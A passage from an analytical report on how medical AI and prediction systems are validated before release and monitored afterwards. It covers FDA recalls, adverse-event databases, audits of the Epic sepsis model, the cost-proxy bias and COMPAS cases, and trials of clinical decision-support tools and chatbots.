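Lin and colleagues list reasons for the recalls of 40 devices, of which only one was recalled for low sensitivity. Other reasons include low battery life, a probe handle that could crack, grease that caused artefacts in head scans, and software that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans. A test of accuracy on stored images would have missed most of these faults. If weak validation had caused the recalls, one would expect many of them to involve inaccurate models.

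Lee and colleagues, however, attribute 109 of the 182 recalls they studied to diagnostic or measurement errors. This category is broad. It can include model failures, but a flipped image or a faulty sensor can also produce a wrong diagnosis even if the algorithm works exactly as it did in testing.

Chen and colleagues examined the root causes that firms gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Firms attributed 42% of the recalls to software design, 8% to device design, and only seven (4%) to a change in the software. They were still investigating another 23%. Design faults are usually present at launch, so these figures suggest that launch faults greatly outnumber faults that updates introduce.

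Recall records can't show how common degradation is. Chen and colleagues' 42 categories of cause include none for a model that loses accuracy because its patient population has changed. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, p is the chance of a fault at launch and d is the number of faults that appear later. Recalls offer some evidence about p but very little about d.

### Adverse-event reports

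Makers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database, and health professionals and patients can report voluntarily. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, account for most of the reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of them, but in their table the four largest product types account for only 82%.

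None of these reports gives the location of the event, 73% don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% have no date. Reports on medical devices in general are more complete, with 43% lacking the reporter's professional status and 22% lacking the date. Without a location or date, an investigator can't tell whether a device's failures all happened at one hospital or followed a particular update.

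The recorded severity is unreliable too. Makers classified two of the 943 events as deaths, but both reports describe the death as unrelated to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis gave a false negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Li and colleagues found a death that the maker had filed as an injury. A stroke patient had vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and could not be revived.

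The number of reports doesn't measure risk either. The glucose meter had 275 reports, but many described users' mistakes, such as inserting an expired cartridge. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two, and in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Few of the reports concern the model itself. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 266 reports, in which 82% of events involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% involved the device, including its algorithm. Patients were harmed in 16%, and users noticed the danger and intervened in 4%. The 4% figure is weak evidence of how often users catch errors, because users who simply ignore bad advice have little reason to file a report.

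*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* points out that staff may also fail to connect an injury with a device, or not know how to report it. Even perfect reporting of individual cases would miss some faults. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, the device is not necessarily at fault, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. Likewise, no report on a single operation could have revealed EuroSCORE's drift.

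### Evidence about patients' outcomes

Recalls and adverse-event reports cover only failures. Finding out whether devices help patients requires studying outcomes, which few makers appear to have done. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

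The paper linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. It describes these trials as prospective, although its table classes four as retrospective. Twelve had posted results. Only three of the 34 had a primary outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes, and the remaining three measured things like workflow.

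These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed a trial that began after clearance unless their separate search of published papers found it. They also judged each trial by its primary outcome, but a trial can record deaths as a secondary outcome. Still, Lin and colleagues read the summaries of an older, smaller set of devices and also found only three that reported patients' outcomes.

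Although outcome trials are lacking, Ren and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices in their sample. But such studies often leave out basic details, so a device can count as validated by a study that outsiders can't evaluate. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ren and colleagues' data, reports that details of the study design were available for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study.

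### Weak testing or effective surveillance?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. The early timing of the recalls is consistent with this, since a design fault that prompts a recall in the first year was probably present at release. But a recall also requires somebody to notice the fault and act on it, so the early recalls could instead be a sign that surveillance works.

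An invented example shows how much detection can matter. Two companies each sell 100 devices, and each has ten faulty ones. If one company finds eight of its faults and the other finds two, the odds of a recall are more than four times as high at the first company, even though its products are no worse.

Public companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but had 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because investors push these companies to launch quickly. Public companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for handling complaints, which would help them find faults. The available records can't separate these explanations.

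Unequal detection is less likely to explain the link between recalls and missing validation. It would do so only if makers watched their untested devices more closely than their tested ones. A company that skips validation probably doesn't take unusual care over monitoring, so its recalls may understate how many faults it has. (Hardware could be an exception, because users notice a broken scanner whether or not anyone is monitoring it.)

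The evidence on whether surveillance works is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that 14 of the 36 devices with adverse-event reports (38.9%) had been recalled, compared with 26 of the 655 without (4.0%). The reports may have prompted some of those recalls, or the same faults may have led to both the reports and the recalls. But 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no linked report, so their makers presumably learned of the faults in some other way.

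Surveillance also looks slow. In Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. If a typical fault was present at launch, patients were exposed to it for about 15 months before the firm acted. Firms had not resolved 108 of the 182 recalls in Lee and colleagues' study, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Recalls don't measure harm, however. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* notes that the FDA's lowest recall class is for products unlikely to cause any health problem.

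Early recalls therefore support the view that testing before release is too weak, at least for the faults that were found. They can't show that surveillance is effective, because that depends on the share of all faults it finds, and nobody knows how many faults there are.

Dai suggested to MedTech Dive that a device could lose its clearance after five years if its maker has published no clinical data and has no later evidence that it works. Lee and colleagues' estimates imply that about four in five of the devices first recalled within five years were first recalled within three, so the deadline would come too late for most of the faults that makers already find. The deadline could help more with faults that nobody reports, because makers would have to measure how well their devices perform in use.

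## Audits of prediction systems already in use

An audit compares a system's scores for everyone it assessed, whether or not it flagged them, with what happened to them afterwards. It can therefore show, for example, the share of sick patients for whom no alert fired. Recalls and adverse-event reports may miss these cases because they begin with a failure that somebody noticed.

Researchers have probably audited the Epic sepsis model more often than any other system in medicine. The model runs inside Epic Systems' patient record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores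 each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and staff see an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

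The study's counts imply that 843 of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, or about 12%. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all hospitalisations, so an alert roughly doubled the odds. (The invented alert in the first section multiplied them by eight.)

Staff had already begun treating many of the flagged patients. The model picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations. Epic replied that hospitals set their own thresholds and that those 183 patients might otherwise have been missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Whether finding 183 patients justifies the alerts depends on how much staff time and unnecessary treatment the other 6,788 flagged hospitalisations led to, which the study didn't measure.

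Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each team defined sepsis. Epic's developers counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the federal government's. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise way to define sepsis.

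This fault was present at launch because the label was chosen during the model's development. A local test would have found it, since the audit used less than eleven months of records from one hospital system. Researchers at a customer hospital published the problem about three years after the model's release. Twenty months of that delay came after the last hospitalisation in the data, while they analysed the records and got the paper published. A hospital that tests a model for its own use can act on the results much sooner.

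### Predictions that came after treatment

A sepsis alert is most useful if it arrives before a doctor suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked how often that happened in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

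The original model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already prescribed them. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran and colleagues measured its effect by excluding more and more of the late scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
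| Scores before the criteria and before any treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations. Patients who triggered an alert before treatment were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random, so these alerts gave staff almost no information.

Label leakage explains only part of the drop. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a hospital stay, when less information is available. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they counted only scores from before treatment began. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

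These results suggest that the advice to test a model locally is incomplete. With the same model and the same patients, a hospital could have obtained an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47, depending on which scores it counted. The first is better than the figure Epic advertised and would have reassured almost anyone. Some other institutions had reported strong performance after counting every score. A local test would have caught this fault only if its designers had considered when a prediction is still useful.

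Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. An AUC isn't enough to test that claim, because an alert about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis might still speed up treatment, for example by prompting a nurse to give an antibiotic that the doctor has already ordered.

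### The alert surge of spring 2020

Another problem appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Epic sepsis model flagged a growing share of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day. In the week of the first case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day. The figure rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% over the next four weeks.

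The hospitals had also cancelled elective operations, so a larger share of the remaining patients were seriously ill. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equalled 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The fall in patient numbers can therefore explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%. The rest must have come from patients who were sicker or whose illness looked more like sepsis to the model.

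The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. One of the researchers says in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported that alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable.

It isn't clear that the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about as well among those with COVID-19 as among those without it. With more very sick patients in the hospital, the share of correct alerts could even have gone up. But staff had less time to respond to alerts, and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

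No test before 2020 could have revealed this surge, but a hospital could have planned for one by deciding in advance how many alerts its nurses could handle. Staff noticed the problem within weeks without any special monitoring. A daily count of alerts would also have shown it, without the wait for labels that an accuracy check requires.

The same hospital took much longer to establish that the model was inaccurate in normal times. Michigan had been calculating scores since October 2018, and its researchers published their validation in June 2021. Staff can compare a sudden surge in alerts with the month before, but they have no better period for comparison if a model has performed badly since its first day. Informal monitoring by users is therefore much better at detecting changes than faults present from the start.

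### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm (an ensemble of decision trees) and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the updated model in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. The old version ran silently alongside the new one. Across the four systems, AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one.

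| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

An alert threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would have received more false alerts. Even after the model was retrained at each site, it still needed to be tested there.

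The new version also predicts sepsis much better before doctors act. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. But their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated septic patients.

The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's septic patients for whom the alert came in time from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70), though any model would have had little time to warn about them.

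Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, silently tested its own retrained copy of a sepsis prediction model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 for the same 198,494 encounters, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was applied. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Those patients rarely had sepsis, and including them probably made the model look better than it would to a doctor on a ward.

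Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, got a less favourable result when it silently tested the second version without retraining it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compares two ways of evaluating the model on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The usual method takes each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the whole stay for patients who never develop it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Checking at every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

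The usual method overstates the model's performance, partly because it discards false alerts that fire long before a patient becomes septic. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences. It doesn't always give such poor results, however. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 when they assessed individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs, did not raise the model's score.

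The studies also differ on how to handle the number of alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for eight hours after one fires, which greatly reduced the total in their simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later alert that matters. A hospital that wants to silence alerts should therefore test the system with the silencing rule in place instead of adding the rule afterwards.

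Hospitals kept using the original model after its faults were published, and even after a repaired version was released. Michigan turned its alerts back on at some point after the 2020 pause. It didn't switch to the new version until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published the AUC of 0.63. Epic told the four-system study's team that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Any hospital among them that had adopted the original in 2018 had been using it for about seven years.

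The new version's effect on deaths is still unknown, since none of these validations set out to measure it.

### How fast performance declines

The Epic audits mostly compare places or versions rather than years. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), one of the longest studies of degradation, followed the seven kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well, but the regression models increasingly overestimated risk. The random forest and the neural network continued to overestimate it only slightly. The regression models' error grew mainly because of a change in how often patients developed kidney injury.

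No test in 2003 could have found this drift, but an annual comparison of predicted and observed rates would have found it and required little more than a spreadsheet.

The ratio of average predicted risk to observed mortality for EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, grew by roughly 7% a year. The sepsis alerts changed far more quickly in 2020, when the share of patients who triggered one more than doubled in three weeks. A hospital that checks calibration once a year could manage a change as slow as EuroSCORE's, but it would discover one as fast as the change in sepsis alerts far too late.

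Performance held in several shorter studies. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the revised Epic model between March and August 2024, but this is limited evidence of stability. At EuroSCORE's rate, predicted risks would have moved by only about 3% in that time. The team also tracked how well the model separated septic patients from others, and neither EuroSCORE's AUC nor the kidney models' ranking had declined much even over a decade.

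*Driving Healthcare Innovation* describes 77 days of monitoring a model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients. The model's developers report that it performed well throughout, apart from a sudden drop in the number of predictions, which they traced to a technical fault and repaired. Like the image-format problem in the kidney-ultrasound trial, the drop came from a broken data feed rather than a gradual change in patients. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that checks in the first weeks after release should concentrate on the data feed, while calibration matters more as the model ages.

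A model's performance can also be stable but poor. The original Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan for 2018–2019 and 0.62 for 2018–2020, although the two studies overlap and define sepsis slightly differently. A dashboard set to detect a decline from the AUC at launch would not have raised an alert.

Differences between hospitals may affect ranking more than the passage of time. In data from 2023 to 2025, the original model's AUC was 0.19 higher at the best of the four health systems than at the worst. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes similar variation across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and 2022. A local test before release can measure that variation, but calibration needs repeated checks.

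### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

An audit can find serious harm even when a system predicts its label well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra support, such as additional nursing and appointments. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received the score and decided whether they qualified.

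The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

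This fault was present at launch and did not result from drift. An ordinary local validation would probably have missed it, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. To find it, a tester would have had to compare the scores with patients' health and break the results down by race. Academic researchers did this with one hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 and published their results in 2019. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

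Ordinary monitoring wouldn't have helped much either, since a dashboard comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown no problem in any month. The remedy in this case was to ask a better question than whether the cost predictions were accurate. Someone could have done this before or after release, but doing it before would have been less disruptive because no health system had yet built its enrolment rules around the score.

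COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is a more disputed example. Judges in Broward County, Florida, could consult it when deciding whether to release people before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked who reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

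COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, objected that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score did reoffend. Both sets of figures are correct, because the groups reoffended at different rates (51% and 39%). Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value gives

false positive rate = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity.

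If two groups have different prevalence but the same PPV, their false positive rates can be equal only if the score detects a smaller share of reoffenders in the higher-prevalence group. So a developer can't equalise all three measures unless the score is perfect. Whether COMPAS was flawed therefore depends partly on which errors a court most wants to avoid.

The racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates was probably there from the start, since it follows from the score's accuracy and the difference in recorded reoffending. COMPAS relies partly on a questionnaire, so to find the disparity before release, the county would have had to give defendants the questionnaire, hide the scores from judges, wait two years and then compare error rates by race. The journalists could audit COMPAS only because the scores were public records, which is rarely true of scores from hospital or lending models.

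### What published audits leave out

Published audits almost certainly over-represent failures. Researchers have more reason to examine a system they already suspect, and a finding that a popular model works as claimed attracts less attention. A hospital that tests a model and finds it adequate usually has no reason to publish the result. Many successes of validation before release also go unreported, because hospitals seldom announce that they have rejected a bad model.

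Developers' own studies may err in the other direction. Epic's figures for its first model were far above Michigan's, but its claim for the second, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, falls within the range that Wong, Currey and colleagues found independently. Outside scrutiny of the first model may have made the company more careful, but a hospital couldn't have known from Epic's numbers alone which of the two claims to trust.

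An audit's results also depend on the hospital where it is done. Large academic centres have the researchers to carry out audits, but they treat complicated patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict. The revised Epic model had its lowest AUCs at Michigan and Oregon, the two systems that contributed only such centres. Michigan's result of 0.63 for the original model may therefore be near the bottom of the range, and the model may have worked better at some of the hospitals that kept it.

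Researchers cannot use these audits to estimate what share of deployed systems are faulty. The audits are also a biased guide to when faults arise, because most cover one period at one or a few sites. That is enough to reveal a poor label or a bad threshold but not a gradual decline in performance, which is partly why most of the best-known faults were present at launch.

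## Trials with real users and patients

The audits of the Epic sepsis model compared its scores with patients' diagnoses, so they couldn't show whether the alerts changed how patients were treated. In a trial, researchers give some people a system's advice, withhold it from others and compare the results. This tests the person and the system together, and it can measure the outcomes of decisions as well as the accuracy of the advice.

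Suppose a group of clinicians would make 100 serious mistakes in a month. A tool flags 80 of them, clinicians correct half of the flagged mistakes, and one correction in ten spares a patient harm, so the tool helps four patients. If its developers improve it to flag 90 mistakes, it helps 4.5. If clinicians instead correct three-quarters of the original 80, it helps six. An accuracy test would measure only how many mistakes the tool flags.

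### From silent trials to randomised trials

Developers can approach a full trial in stages. After a silent trial, they can show the output to users who are working on past or invented cases, so that no patient depends on the answer. In a staged rollout, a few clinicians or wards use the system on real patients while the team looks for problems. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the advice at random, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

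*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier stages for CathEF, a model that estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray videos of its arteries. The team first ran it silently, then let cardiologists see its estimates, then monitored its use. With help from a related model, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%, so the students benefited much more.

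Clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute also rated the models' reports, and 78% of the 638 ratings were positive. But they rated only 15% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues say that clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases, so the ratings can't replace measuring accuracy. A rollout without a comparison group can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the models.

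Strictly speaking, only silent trials and tests on past or invented cases are pre-deployment validation, because a staged rollout affects real decisions from its first day. A randomised trial on patients is a limited release with unusually good monitoring. Some of the best evidence about AI advice therefore comes from studies that combine validation with monitoring.

### Members of the public using chatbots

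Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested users on invented cases in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

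The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group relied on an internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. Only about 43% of all answers gave the right response, and using a model made no significant difference.

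Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants also struggled to recognise good suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

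The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios, but the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

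Monitoring a released chatbot might not have revealed the problem either. The operator can read the conversation, but it doesn't include the symptoms a user forgot to mention or what the user did afterwards. In the experiment, the researchers knew both because they had written the symptoms and asked participants for a decision.

However, the participants weren't ill. People with real symptoms can describe what they feel instead of what they have read, and they have more reason to keep asking questions. But they may also be frightened or confused, so it isn't clear whether they would do better or worse.

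### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, it introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to comment on a patient's record. Clinicians had to click a button to get its comments. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 responses, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

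Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to see the tool's responses and ran the tool silently for the rest. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen the responses.

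| Errors in | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Red alerts went unresolved in 35–40% of visits in both groups, only slightly less often when clinicians could see them than when they were hidden. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool's responses arrived too late to be useful, because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Earlier testing hadn't revealed the slowdown. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

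Penda also appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. These gains came from faster software, revised instructions to the model and coaching, not from a more capable model.

A silent trial at full scale could have found the delay, but it couldn't have shown that clinicians would ignore the alerts. Because Penda made the changes at about the same time, the study can't show which mattered most. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

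The physicians judged the notes rather than the patients, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most errors remained. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

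Penda's reviewers thought the tool might have helped to prevent two patients' deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain. The tool raised several red alerts, but it was running silently because the clinician was in the control group. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels whose clinician had the tool. It recommended oxygen, but red alerts weren't reliably visible that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Patients can therefore die because a useful tool is withheld for testing or because it is released before its alerts work properly.

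### The later trial of patients' outcomes

Penda's follow-up calls found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days after a visit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on patients more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

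Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the control group.

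The trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one, because few treatments failed in either group. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the number of patients needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 17,300 patients in each group, nearly four times as many as this one had. It would need even more because patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results.

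The tool did improve clinical officers' decisions. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers who had it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. But officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%.

Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, which may have weakened its effect. The control group may also have benefited from the tool earlier, since the trial began only four days after the previous rollout ended. During that rollout, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at first fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning from it. (Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance could instead erode clinicians' skills.)

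### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software selected which mammograms one radiologist could read alone and which needed two, and it helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

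The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that a rise of up to 20% would be acceptable. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin, so the trial rules out an unacceptable rise in interval cancers but doesn't prove a fall.

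Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

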